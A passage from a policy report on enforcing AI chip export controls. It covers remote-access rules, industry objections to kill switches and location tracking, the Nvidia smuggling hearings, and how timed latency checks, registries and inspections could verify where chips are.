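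The remote-access rule that BIS issued at the same time gives data-centre operators abroad a larger role in enforcement. BIS (2026) said it aimed to bring the controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Morrison Foerster add that the licence requirement covers later changes of use. An operator that bought its chips to serve other customers may therefore need a licence before it gives Chinese companies more than the permitted 12,000,000 TPP. The rule still applies if the chips are inside a foreign-made machine. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

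The United States itself is a large exception to the rule. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres on American soil. Most of that is probably ByteDance, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, though the researchers' range runs from 10,000 to 200,000. A reporting rule could replace this estimate with the true number, which ByteDance's cloud providers could get from their invoices.

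It is less clear that these rentals are a danger. ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business, and some of the chips may serve that business rather than a Chinese AI laboratory. Rogelberg also cites the Carnegie Endowment's view that Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in third countries because the American government can gather intelligence more easily in the United States. If so, a ban on renting there would move some of the work to places where the government sees less of it, much as Egan and Heim feared. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them, and that earlier policy had deliberately allowed remote access.

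BIS has narrowed but not abandoned its position that cloud computing falls outside export law, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, and the new control still applies to the movement of chips. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill from Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, would extend export controls to remote access itself. In principle, this could cover chips that never leave the United States. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the bill had passed the House.

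A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, appeared in June 2026 with sponsors from both parties. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026), it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. This could help providers that already want to cooperate, but it would do nothing about those that prefer not to ask who their customers are.

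### Privacy and cost

Customers pay providers partly for secrecy. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to read a customer's data, and Egan and Heim expected the industry to react strongly to any rule that weakened this protection. They argue that chip-hours, network set-ups and company registers are enough for the basic scheme, and that it concerns a small number of large companies, not private individuals.

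That answer works well for identity checks and compute totals, but less well for finer questions, such as whether a developer trained on data about dangerous viruses or ran a required safety test. A provider cannot settle these without seeing code or data, unless the chip can supply proof. Even a compute total can be a trade secret, since a competitor may infer from it that a new model is coming, and several of the largest providers develop their own models. This is another reason to prefer having companies report to a government office rather than exchange information with each other.

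Banking also shows how expensive these rules can become. US financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expect compute rules to cost far less, because few companies can rent out enough chips to train a leading model and few customers want that many. They suggested starting at the compute used for models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the customers affected could afford some extra paperwork.

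Costs would rise as training runs grew and more customers crossed a fixed threshold. The burden would be greatest for smaller providers, because they would need much the same compliance staff as Microsoft or Amazon but would have to spread the expense over far fewer customers.

### Private and foreign data centres

A company that trains on its own chips has no outside provider to report it. Some of the largest owners of AI chips, such as Google and Meta, are also leading developers. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house data centres, but concede that a developer and its own data-centre staff both gain from a false report. The same is true to a lesser degree where a provider has invested in its customer. The remedies Heim and colleagues propose include protecting whistleblowers, having the regulator carry out direct inspections, and setting rules to keep the two sides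 of the business independent.

When a developer runs its own cluster, the operator's report is just another report by the developer, and somebody else has to check it. This is a serious weakness because it affects several of the companies a regulator would most want to watch. The history of banking gives little reason to rely on self-restraint. American banks often ignored their reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce them, and began to comply in large numbers only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

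A regulator must also know that a private cluster exists. Heim and colleagues suggest a register of chip sales and transfers for this purpose, so a scheme that works through operators would still need information from chip makers and distributors.

Strict rules in one country may send customers to operators in another. Some governments might welcome the business, as Ireland attracted multinationals with low corporate taxes. Others have reasons to distrust an American reporting scheme. In 2022 the US government used its surveillance law to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, and the European Court of Justice has struck down two agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States. Heim and colleagues propose that in allied countries the provider report to the customer's own government, which would then share some of the information with the US government.

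Asking operators to identify their customers works only if the operators are honest. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Rogelberg puts the value of those chips at $7.5 billion or more. If the suspicion is correct, the government would not have learned where the chips were by asking Megaspeed to identify its customers.

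Heim and colleagues suggest denying countries access to advanced chips unless they adopt the rules, as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would. They model this on the way banks in countries with lax money-laundering laws risk losing access to the American financial system. They acknowledge that this could hurt American chip companies.

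## The case chip makers and their customers make against it

Chip companies would lose sales if governments cut off more countries, but their public objections go well beyond lost sales. Most of these objections arose in the debate over the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025. It would require exporters of advanced chips to have a way to confirm where the chips are. Nvidia, the industry's trade associations and some security specialists argue that controls built into chips make them less secure, that nobody has shown such controls to work at a reasonable cost, and that foreign customers will not trust hardware that the American government can control. These claims are independent, so even a perfectly secure location check might put buyers off.

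It also matters which control the opponents have in mind. Several of the best arguments against remote shutdown have little force against location checks.

### Security

Reber's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* set out Nvidia's security argument in August 2025. It is mainly about kill switches, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely without its owner's consent, and backdoors, which are hidden ways around a system's normal protections. Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processors, or GPUs, and its GPUs also run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Reber calls a shutdown function common to all of them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because an attacker who learned to use it could switch off equipment that people's lives depend on.

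Engineers usually protect a system with several layers of safeguards, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. A kill switch undermines this because a single command overrides everything else. Reber adds that governments and companies have until now tried to fix weaknesses in processors, as they hurried to do when researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that let programs read data they should not see. A law requiring kill switches would instead force companies to create a weakness.

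Reber and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a group that also opposes backdoors in encryption, cite the Clipper chip as a precedent. The US National Security Agency developed this chip in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while leaving the government a way to decrypt them. Only one commercial phone ever used it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious design flaw. Users could forge the data field that gave the government access, and so keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The Center says the flaw allowed unauthorised access through the government's back door, but that is not what Blaze showed. The Clipper chip is therefore better evidence that users can evade a built-in control and that buyers may reject a product with one than that hackers will take the control over.

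None of these objections applies very well to a location check. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a 2025 article on the bill, points out that a check that measures how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. The check also would not expose the data the chip is processing.

The Center has a different objection that does apply. American and allied armed forces, governments and companies use the same chips as everyone else, so an attacker who broke into the checking system might learn where their chips are. How much this matters would depend on how precise the records are. The rough location of a large commercial data centre is of little use to an attacker, because the address is usually public, but the location of a military site may be more useful. The Center also worries about old chips staying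 in service with unfixed flaws, which is a risk with any added function.

The Center's most alarming scenario, in which attackers disable American chips everywhere, requires the chips to have a shutdown function. The Senate version of the bill would tell the Commerce and Defense Departments to study ways of altering how illegally acquired chips work. The Center treats this as though manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch, but this provision would require only a study. Still, the concern has some basis, because the Center notes that the research organisation RAND had already proposed operating licences for chips in January 2024.

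Reber does not object to all monitoring. Nvidia supports software that reports on a chip's performance and faults with the user's knowledge and consent, and Reber puts the "find my phone" feature in the same class because the phone's owner controls it. But he compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. By the standard of user consent and control, a voluntary location check would be acceptable, but it is less clear whether a compulsory one would be.

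### Feasibility and cost

In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms that it called "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The association's president, John Neuffer, offered to work with Congress on other ways to prevent diversion, but said that rushing to legislate costly and unproven features could damage trust in American chips.

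The association and other trade groups had made the argument at more length in a July 2025 letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. They objected that demonstrations in controlled settings show little about how a system would perform across tens of millions of chips and servers, including those already in use, when some owners are trying to defeat it. Many data centres have an intermittent internet connection or none, so a chip inside one could not reliably respond to a distant server. Buyers could also get around the system by renting chips abroad or carrying data across a border to use chips there. The groups wanted Congress to give the export-control agencies more money first, and to have NIST, the government's standards institute, test the technology before any law required it.

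The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that some methods of locating chips would be easy to cheat. An owner can fake the location a chip reports or the one inferred from its position in a network. The Center considers timing methods complex and often too unreliable to identify a precise place, although a regulator who only wants to know whether a chip has left Malaysia for China may not need that precision.

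Even a correct location might not show who is using a chip. The Center gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be in a Google or Microsoft data centre or belong to a Chinese shell company training a model. This is probably the best objection to location checks. At Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, a location check might have caught any chips that went to China but would not have shown who was using the ones that stayed.

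The Center's claim about running costs is harder to assess because the Center gives no figures. It expects the mechanisms to need extra components, electricity and processing time, and argues that even a slight loss of performance adds up. A 1% slowdown would add about 700,000 chip-hours to the training run of 69 million chip-hours in the earlier example. But a location check only requires a chip to exchange a short message with a server occasionally, which should take far less than 1% of its time. The objection is stronger against a mechanism that measures or licenses everything a chip does.

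Supporters answer the charge of infeasibility by pointing to what is already in the chips. James Petrie, a specialist in compute security at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's own documentation, its processors already contain the key they would need to prove their identity. If so, Nvidia could add location checks through a firmware update and would not have to redesign the chip, which normally takes two or three years. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that the update might take as little as six months and cost less than a million dollars, not counting the servers that would time the replies. Somebody had also already demonstrated the method on H100s. (The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter AI rules and is a donor to Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.)

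This is a good answer to "infeasible", at least for recent chips with an internet connection, but a weaker one to "untested", because a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show how the checks would work at hundreds of sites where some owners have a reason to cheat. The bill's supporters don't claim that the checks would always work. The office of Sen. Cotton, the bill's Senate sponsor, conceded in a March 2026 letter that "no tool is foolproof." The two sides disagree partly about how well a tool must work before a law requires it.

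### Buyers' trust

The trust objection is harder to answer with better engineering, because a foreign buyer might accept that hackers could never use a shutdown function and still object that the American government could. A location check gives that government much less power over the buyer than a shutdown function, but it still gives it information about the buyer's equipment, perhaps including chips in ministries or defence companies.

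*The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, in the trade publication DQI, accepted that companies may have sound commercial reasons to verify where chips are. But it warned that a government mandate would give the impression that Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology, and would make customers doubt the technology's security and privacy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks such doubts could lead countries to choose other suppliers, including Chinese ones, although Transformer judged in 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and scale.

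China's government is the best-known example of a distrustful customer. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to stay within American export limits. The Trump administration had blocked its sale in April and lifted the block about two weeks before the summons.

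The regulator alleged that H20s could be tracked and turned off remotely. It cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for locating and disabling chips was mature, and mentioned American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips. The translation quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) says more directly that the experts "revealed" that the chips have these functions.

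Neither piece of evidence shows that an H20 can do what the regulator alleged. A company can develop a technology without putting it in a particular product, and a bill before Congress shows what lawmakers want rather than what a chip contains. If anything, the bill suggests that its sponsors thought existing chips did not yet report their locations. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control, and published Reber's statement soon afterwards.

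The summons gives the trust objection some support even if the allegation was false, because it shows that a proposal alone can give a government grounds to question the chips. It is weaker evidence of how other buyers would react. China is the main target of the export controls and is trying to rely less on foreign chips, so its regulators had other reasons to discourage purchases of the H20. The reaction of a customer in Europe, India or the Gulf would be better evidence.

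Some companies expect tracking to help their sales. In June 2026, six of them wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They argued that verification would reassure manufacturers and customers that they were obeying the law, and would bring faster export approvals and larger deals. This makes sense for countries where every sale needs a licence, because a buyer there who refuses a tracked chip may wait a long time for an untracked one or never get it.

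Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, found a similar view at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that sells Nvidia systems and has a regional base in Malaysia. Richard Rudometkin, its head of global sales, said the new American licence rules were time-consuming for honest customers who had already passed background checks, and worried about "vilifying an entire region." But the company would promise to install Nvidia's monitoring tool if that would help customers get their chips approved. Rudometkin is a seller, and a foreign defence ministry might feel differently.

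### How Nvidia's position changed

Early in the debate, Nvidia disputed that chip smuggling was much of a problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in Taiwan in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." That December the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that helps owners of many GPUs monitor them. The tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

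Nvidia may have been more forthcoming in private. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and trained physicist who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had said they could implement the bill's requirements. According to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

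This account is one side's recollection of a conversation, and Foster wants the bill to pass. It is also unclear how much the representatives conceded. The bill as drafted would accept site inspections or company statements as well as signals from the chips, and Nvidia could easily have agreed to inspections and statements while doubting the signals. The account is still plausible, because Nvidia was already selling chips that could prove their identity and distributing software that could help locate them.

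Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require an advanced GPU to have a licence to operate, verified before the chip could connect. This would be much closer to the control Reber wrote against. The plan also lends some support to the industry's suspicion that a location mandate would lead to further demands.

Nvidia itself then began to require tracking. In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It described Fleet Intelligence as a secure tool that lets customers verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. It also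 said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

The tool uses data reported by the server and communication delays to check whether a chip is in an authorised place, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small part of the world's stock. The company gave no start date and did not say whether customers must install the tool on chips they already own, according to *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The same report cautioned against thinking of the tool as a built-in GPS device or a remote off-switch.

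Nvidia can therefore keep its position on kill switches and still require Fleet Intelligence. The new policy is harder to reconcile with Reber's defence of optional software under the user's control, since a neocloud that wants Nvidia's chips can no longer decline the software. The requirement also weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for commercial data centres with ordinary internet connections. The Semiconductor Industry Association could still consistently argue that a company requiring software for some of its customers differs from a law that covers every exported chip.

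Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. Asked about smuggling, he said he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, accused him of misleading investors and the public about diversion. Huang replied that his earlier statements were not lies, because he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips. In his written testimony, he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to detect and prevent smuggling, but said he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

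He also blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Huang told the senators that Nvidia stopped selling to one customer, Megaspeed, in June 2025, after inspections of the company's data centres left the impression that it "did not want us to look at some of the boxes." Megaspeed reportedly went on receiving Nvidia chips from other Nvidia customers, according to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but he did not give a number.

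McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the hearings showed the danger of leaving private companies to enforce export controls. The hearings also weaken the trade groups' 2025 argument that existing methods should be tried for longer before Congress requires new ones. Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's sites and stopped its own sales, but the chips apparently kept arriving. A tracking tool could have helped if Megaspeed had been required to run it on every chip, whoever the seller was. Under its new policy, Nvidia decides which customers must use the tool and what happens when a chip stops reporting, and it also earns revenue from those customers.

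## Can a regulator know where a chip is?

Nvidia's chief executive now accepts that smugglers take servers containing the company's chips into China, but nobody knows how many. A regulator looking for those chips could send inspectors, demand paperwork, or time each chip's reply to a message from a trusted computer. Timing replies is probably the cheapest way to check many chips, but it is much better at confirming that a chip has stayed near its registered site than at finding one that has left.

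### Evidence of smuggling

Justice Department indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, according to Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with Tavenner, he said that American investigators have little chance to intercept most AI chips because they are made outside the United States, and that every resale on the way to the user gives smugglers another opportunity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that there are only a few large distributors, but they work with many small resellers around the world.

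In the simplest scheme, a server company sells to a customer it believes is legitimate, and the server ends up in Hong Kong or Shenzhen, as Feldgoise described to Marketplace (2025). C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, has mapped other routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. The group also traced the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under American scrutiny.

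A 2026 indictment suggests how far smugglers may go to deceive inspectors. Federal prosecutors in New York charged three men linked to Super Micro, a large American server maker, including an executive and a senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the real servers had already gone to China, and the group allegedly set out non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers for inspectors to find. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

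*US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) relays a Reuters report that American officials hid tracking devices in the packaging of selected Dell and Super Micro servers, and sometimes inside the servers. Trackers can help build a case against a suspected smuggler, but officials can hardly hide one in every server that leaves a factory.

Estimates of the number of smuggled chips have risen a good deal. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, expected that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried, but hoped that enforcement would hold the number to tens or hundreds (CNAS 2023). The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, uses an estimate of 140,000 for 2024. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. If those 450,000 chips were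 as fast as H100s, they could do about fourteen training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each lasting 90 days.

These figures are estimates from statistical models that researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS built from the known cases, and they depend heavily on how much smuggling the researchers assume nobody has detected. Feldgoise says the undetected share might be 50% or 90%. If investigators knew of 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 200,000 at 50% and a million at 90%. The true number could therefore be well above or below 450,000, although even 140,000 a year is far more than CNAS hoped for.

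### How a timed check works

The method relies on a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place.

1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature with the chip's public key.
4. The landmark, or a central server, works out how far away the chip could be.

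Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot record one answer and play it back later from somewhere else.

The distance comes from the speed of the signal. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the formula

D = T × v

where D is the greatest possible distance in kilometres, T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds and v is the signal's speed in kilometres per millisecond. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in optical fibre. A landmark measures the journey in both directions, so it has to halve the result.

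Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a signed reply after 10 milliseconds, which leaves 5 milliseconds for each direction:

5 × 300 = 1,500 km at the speed of light in a vacuum

5 × 200 = 1,000 km in fibre

The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,200 km from Singapore, and Hainan is more than 1,900 km away. As long as the key is still inside the chip, the chip cannot be in either place. It could still be outside Singapore, because a circle of 1,500 km around the city takes in all of peninsular Malaysia and reaches as far as Bangkok. The check would be good enough to enforce a rule against sending chips to China, but not a licence that names a particular building.

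IAPS similarly distinguishes between showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country and finding where in the world it is. It thought the first capability was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, but that the second still had unsolved problems. Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must lie where their circles overlap. IAPS cites algorithms with a typical error below 10 km when landmarks are plentiful and well placed, but most academic work on the subject does not consider owners who try to cheat.

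### Fast replies and slow ones

An owner can easily delay a reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but nobody can make a signal travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one is very weak evidence of where it is. A reply after 40 milliseconds would put the chip within 6,000 km of Singapore, so it could be in Singapore itself or almost anywhere in China.

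The regulator has to choose a cut-off for the reply time. A chip in mainland China would need at least about 14.7 milliseconds to reply to Singapore by any means, and at least about 22 milliseconds through fibre. Setting the limit at 22 milliseconds rather than 14.7 would let more chips pass that are where their owners say they are, but a chip in China might also pass if its connection were faster than ordinary fibre.

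A chip can fail a location test even when its reported location is correct, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that might go through Stockholm twice and travel 11,050 km to cover 7,500 km. After experiments with real network timings, IAPS thought that chips might fail a test based on the speed of light in a vacuum more than half the time, even when they were relatively close to the landmark. It suggested having landmarks time their connections to each other to measure the normal delay in each region.

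A landmark close to the data centre also helps. A chip in Singapore has plenty of time to reply to a landmark in the same city. Location is harder to verify near a forbidden country. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, so a landmark in Seoul would need a reply within 4 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao, assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad, so the limit there would be less than 0.7 milliseconds. Delays from ordinary network equipment could use up much of that time.

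### Why GPS does not work

GPS can locate a phone to within a few metres, but it is poorly suited to locating chips in a data centre. A GPS receiver needs clear satellite signals, which have trouble reaching a chip surrounded by metal and radio interference. The receiver also calculates and reports its own position, so the regulator has to trust a device that the owner controls.

Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and fairly unsophisticated attackers can imitate them. IAPS mentions one demonstration that cost about $200 and another in which University of Texas at Austin researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting it. Encrypted GPS signals are for military use, and receivers that resist fake signals usually need extra parts that probably would not fit on an AI chip.

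A chip's internet address and the wireless networks around it are also unreliable evidence of its location, because an owner can redirect the traffic or imitate the networks. These methods may be adequate for checking a company that has little to gain from cheating and a lot to lose if caught.

### Comparing the methods

The most thorough assessment so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), which Feldgoise wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It judges methods by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Roughly, this means that the regulator can confirm the result independently, the result is precise enough for the rule, a dishonest owner would find it hard to fake, and the regulator can repeat the check throughout the chip's life.

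CSET found that only timed checks and physical inspections currently meet all four criteria. Avellar and Grunewald, whose paper first appeared as an IAPS report in August 2026, looked for methods that could be ready in about a year and rated how effective each would be. The table shows their ratings beside CSET's findings.

| Method | Main weakness | Effectiveness rating | Meets all four criteria? |
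|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Forged papers and hidden owners | Low | Not assessed |
| Inventory software | Falls short on security | Not rated | No |
| Video inspection | Staged or computer-generated pictures | Medium | No |
| Returning randomly chosen chips | Replicas and swapped serial numbers | High | No |
| Visits by inspectors | Cost, and staged equipment | High | Yes |
| Timed checks | Only work once a chip is installed and connected | High | Yes |

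Visits are the most familiar method. Inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with those on record. The Super Micro case suggests that reading stickers is not enough. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also test whether the equipment works, look for tampered labels and check the identity of the people who show them around. They add that a powered-on chip could sign a message with its key, which a replica could not do. The inspector would then have evidence of the chip's identity and could see where it was.

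Video is cheaper, but an owner might show the auditor another building or a computer-generated picture. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using cameras that sign their footage and having auditors give staff unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular server. They also cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose heavy reliance on inspecting particular facilities in the 1980s contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. A data-centre inspector who visits only registered sites could similarly miss unregistered ones.

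The two reports disagree about mail-in inspections. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or another nearby office. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. CSET counts mail-in inspections among the methods that are not secure enough. Avellar and Grunewald accept that staff would have to recognise copies and swapped serial numbers, so the disagreement is perhaps about how reliably embassy staff could do this.

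If the embassy can do it, the method needs few chips. Suppose a customer has sent 1,000 of its 10,000 chips to China, and BIS asks for 50. The chance that the customer still has all 50 is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If only 100 chips are missing, the chance rises to about 60%, and BIS would have to ask for around 300 chips to have a 95% chance of catching the customer. The burden on honest owners would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year.

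Export papers are useful mainly for checking that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to banned customers. A company's own certificate that its chips are still in place is even weaker, because it adds no independent evidence. A false certificate may help a prosecutor if the company still exists.

### What it would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a timed system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware alone at under $1 million and the network of landmarks at another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for a total of roughly $13 million to $64 million over five years. They cite the 2024 study for these numbers, even though its summary gives a total below $1 million. The lower figure probably covers only the software.

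Spread over a million chips, the landmarks would cost between $2.50 and $12.50 per chip each year, which is small compared with a chip's price of tens of thousands of dollars. The estimate covers the firmware and the servers, but not the staff needed to investigate suspicious results.

CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial." Its researchers compared timed checks with inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, modelling the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks did, although this result depends on the range of costs and of cheating that the researchers thought plausible. The reason may be that each visit to a data centre costs money, whereas a landmark can repeat its test thousands of times for almost nothing. In its summary of the study, CSET concludes that the best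 system would probably combine timed checks with a few inspections.

### Who should run the system

CSET recommends initially letting companies choose any method that meets the four criteria, so that the industry can develop and test different systems. After a trial period, BIS could require the methods that worked best or leave the choice open.

However, a single body should be responsible for reporting from the beginning. This could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. It would know where each chip was supposed to be and check that it was there, even after several sales. At present, that knowledge tends to be lost each time a chip is sold. Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what a reseller does with the chips unless they knew it meant to divert them, though BIS expects them to ask questions when they see warning signs. CSET also wants an independent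 organisation, certified by BIS, to operate the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, because a company that sells chips has a conflict of interest.

The report says location checks have "significant shortcomings" that limit their value and have received too little attention. CSET expects the checks to give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that how much is "unknowable."

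### Registries

To use any of these methods, the regulator needs to know where a chip should be. A reply from Malaysia is reassuring if the owner registered the chip there, and suspicious if the chip should be in Germany. A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and approved location. Similarly, each mobile phone has a unique number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a list of stolen phones.

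BIS already has some of the information in licence applications and export filings, but these show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it has now. The ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but BIS requires logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in its Validated End User programme, which approves certain foreign sites in advance. Avellar and Grunewald suggest BIS could extend this duty to others.

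Resales abroad would be difficult to track. A registry that recorded only exports from the United States would soon be out of date, and a complete one would depend on foreign resellers and governments. BIS would have to build the registry with what Avellar and Grunewald call a relatively small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald do not think this would make up the shortfall. They therefore favour accredited private auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet.

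### When a chip does not reply

A smuggler's easiest response to a timed check is to keep the chip off the internet or block its replies. But a chip may also stop replying because it has broken down, its owner has switched it off or a firewall is blocking the messages. A chip in storage cannot reply at all. A failure to reply can therefore be useful evidence of smuggling, but it does not prove it.

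Suppose a registry contains one million chips, 20,000 of them are in China, and none of those 20,000 reply. Suppose 5% of the other chips also fail to reply in a given week, for innocent reasons. The regulator's list of chips that didn't reply then contains 20,000 smuggled chips and 49,000 others. A chip on the list has a 29% chance of being in China, compared with 2% for a chip chosen at random from the registry.

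Most innocent faults do not last. If 0.5% of the honest owners' chips are still silent after three months, the list contains 4,900 of these chips, and the chance that a chip on it is in China rises to about 80%. The regulator could also look at how the silent chips are grouped. A few in a large data centre are probably broken, but the regulator should visit if no chip in an entire order has ever replied.

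A smuggler who keeps the chips from reporting gains time but draws attention to the customer who bought them. The missing reports draw attention only if the registry includes the chips and sets a deadline for their first report. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a timed check cannot detect diversion during shipping. A reporting deadline would at least let the regulator discover it later, when the chips failed to report. By then they might have been running in China for months, and the buyer might be a shell company that no longer exists.

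A chip's silence is a good enough reason to send an inspector or hold up the customer's next order, but a poor reason to disable the chip automatically, even if the regulator could. In the example, one in five of the chips still silent after three months is silent for an innocent reason.

### Offline sites and older chips

Inspectors could periodically visit data centres that have no internet connection. Machines at a site could also check that they are still together. A specialist interviewed in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* described systems that constantly exchange messages with their neighbours. These messages would not show where the machines were, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid breaking the connection. An inspector could confirm the address once and later check that the group was still complete.

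An older chip can be checked this way only if it has its own protected key to sign a reply and firmware that can communicate with the landmarks. A firmware update could add timed checks to recent models, but Avellar and Grunewald describe the version that has worked on H100s as rudimentary, and they expect Nvidia's own version to appear first on the newer Blackwell chips.

An update is useful only if the owner cannot remove it. The H100 seems to prevent owners from going back to older firmware, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says this protection is probably not secure enough and that new chips might be necessary. It rates timed checks as highly feasible but allows two to four years for them, compared with about one year in Avellar and Grunewald's paper. Part of the difference may be that it covers treaties between rival states, which need stronger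 protection than export controls.

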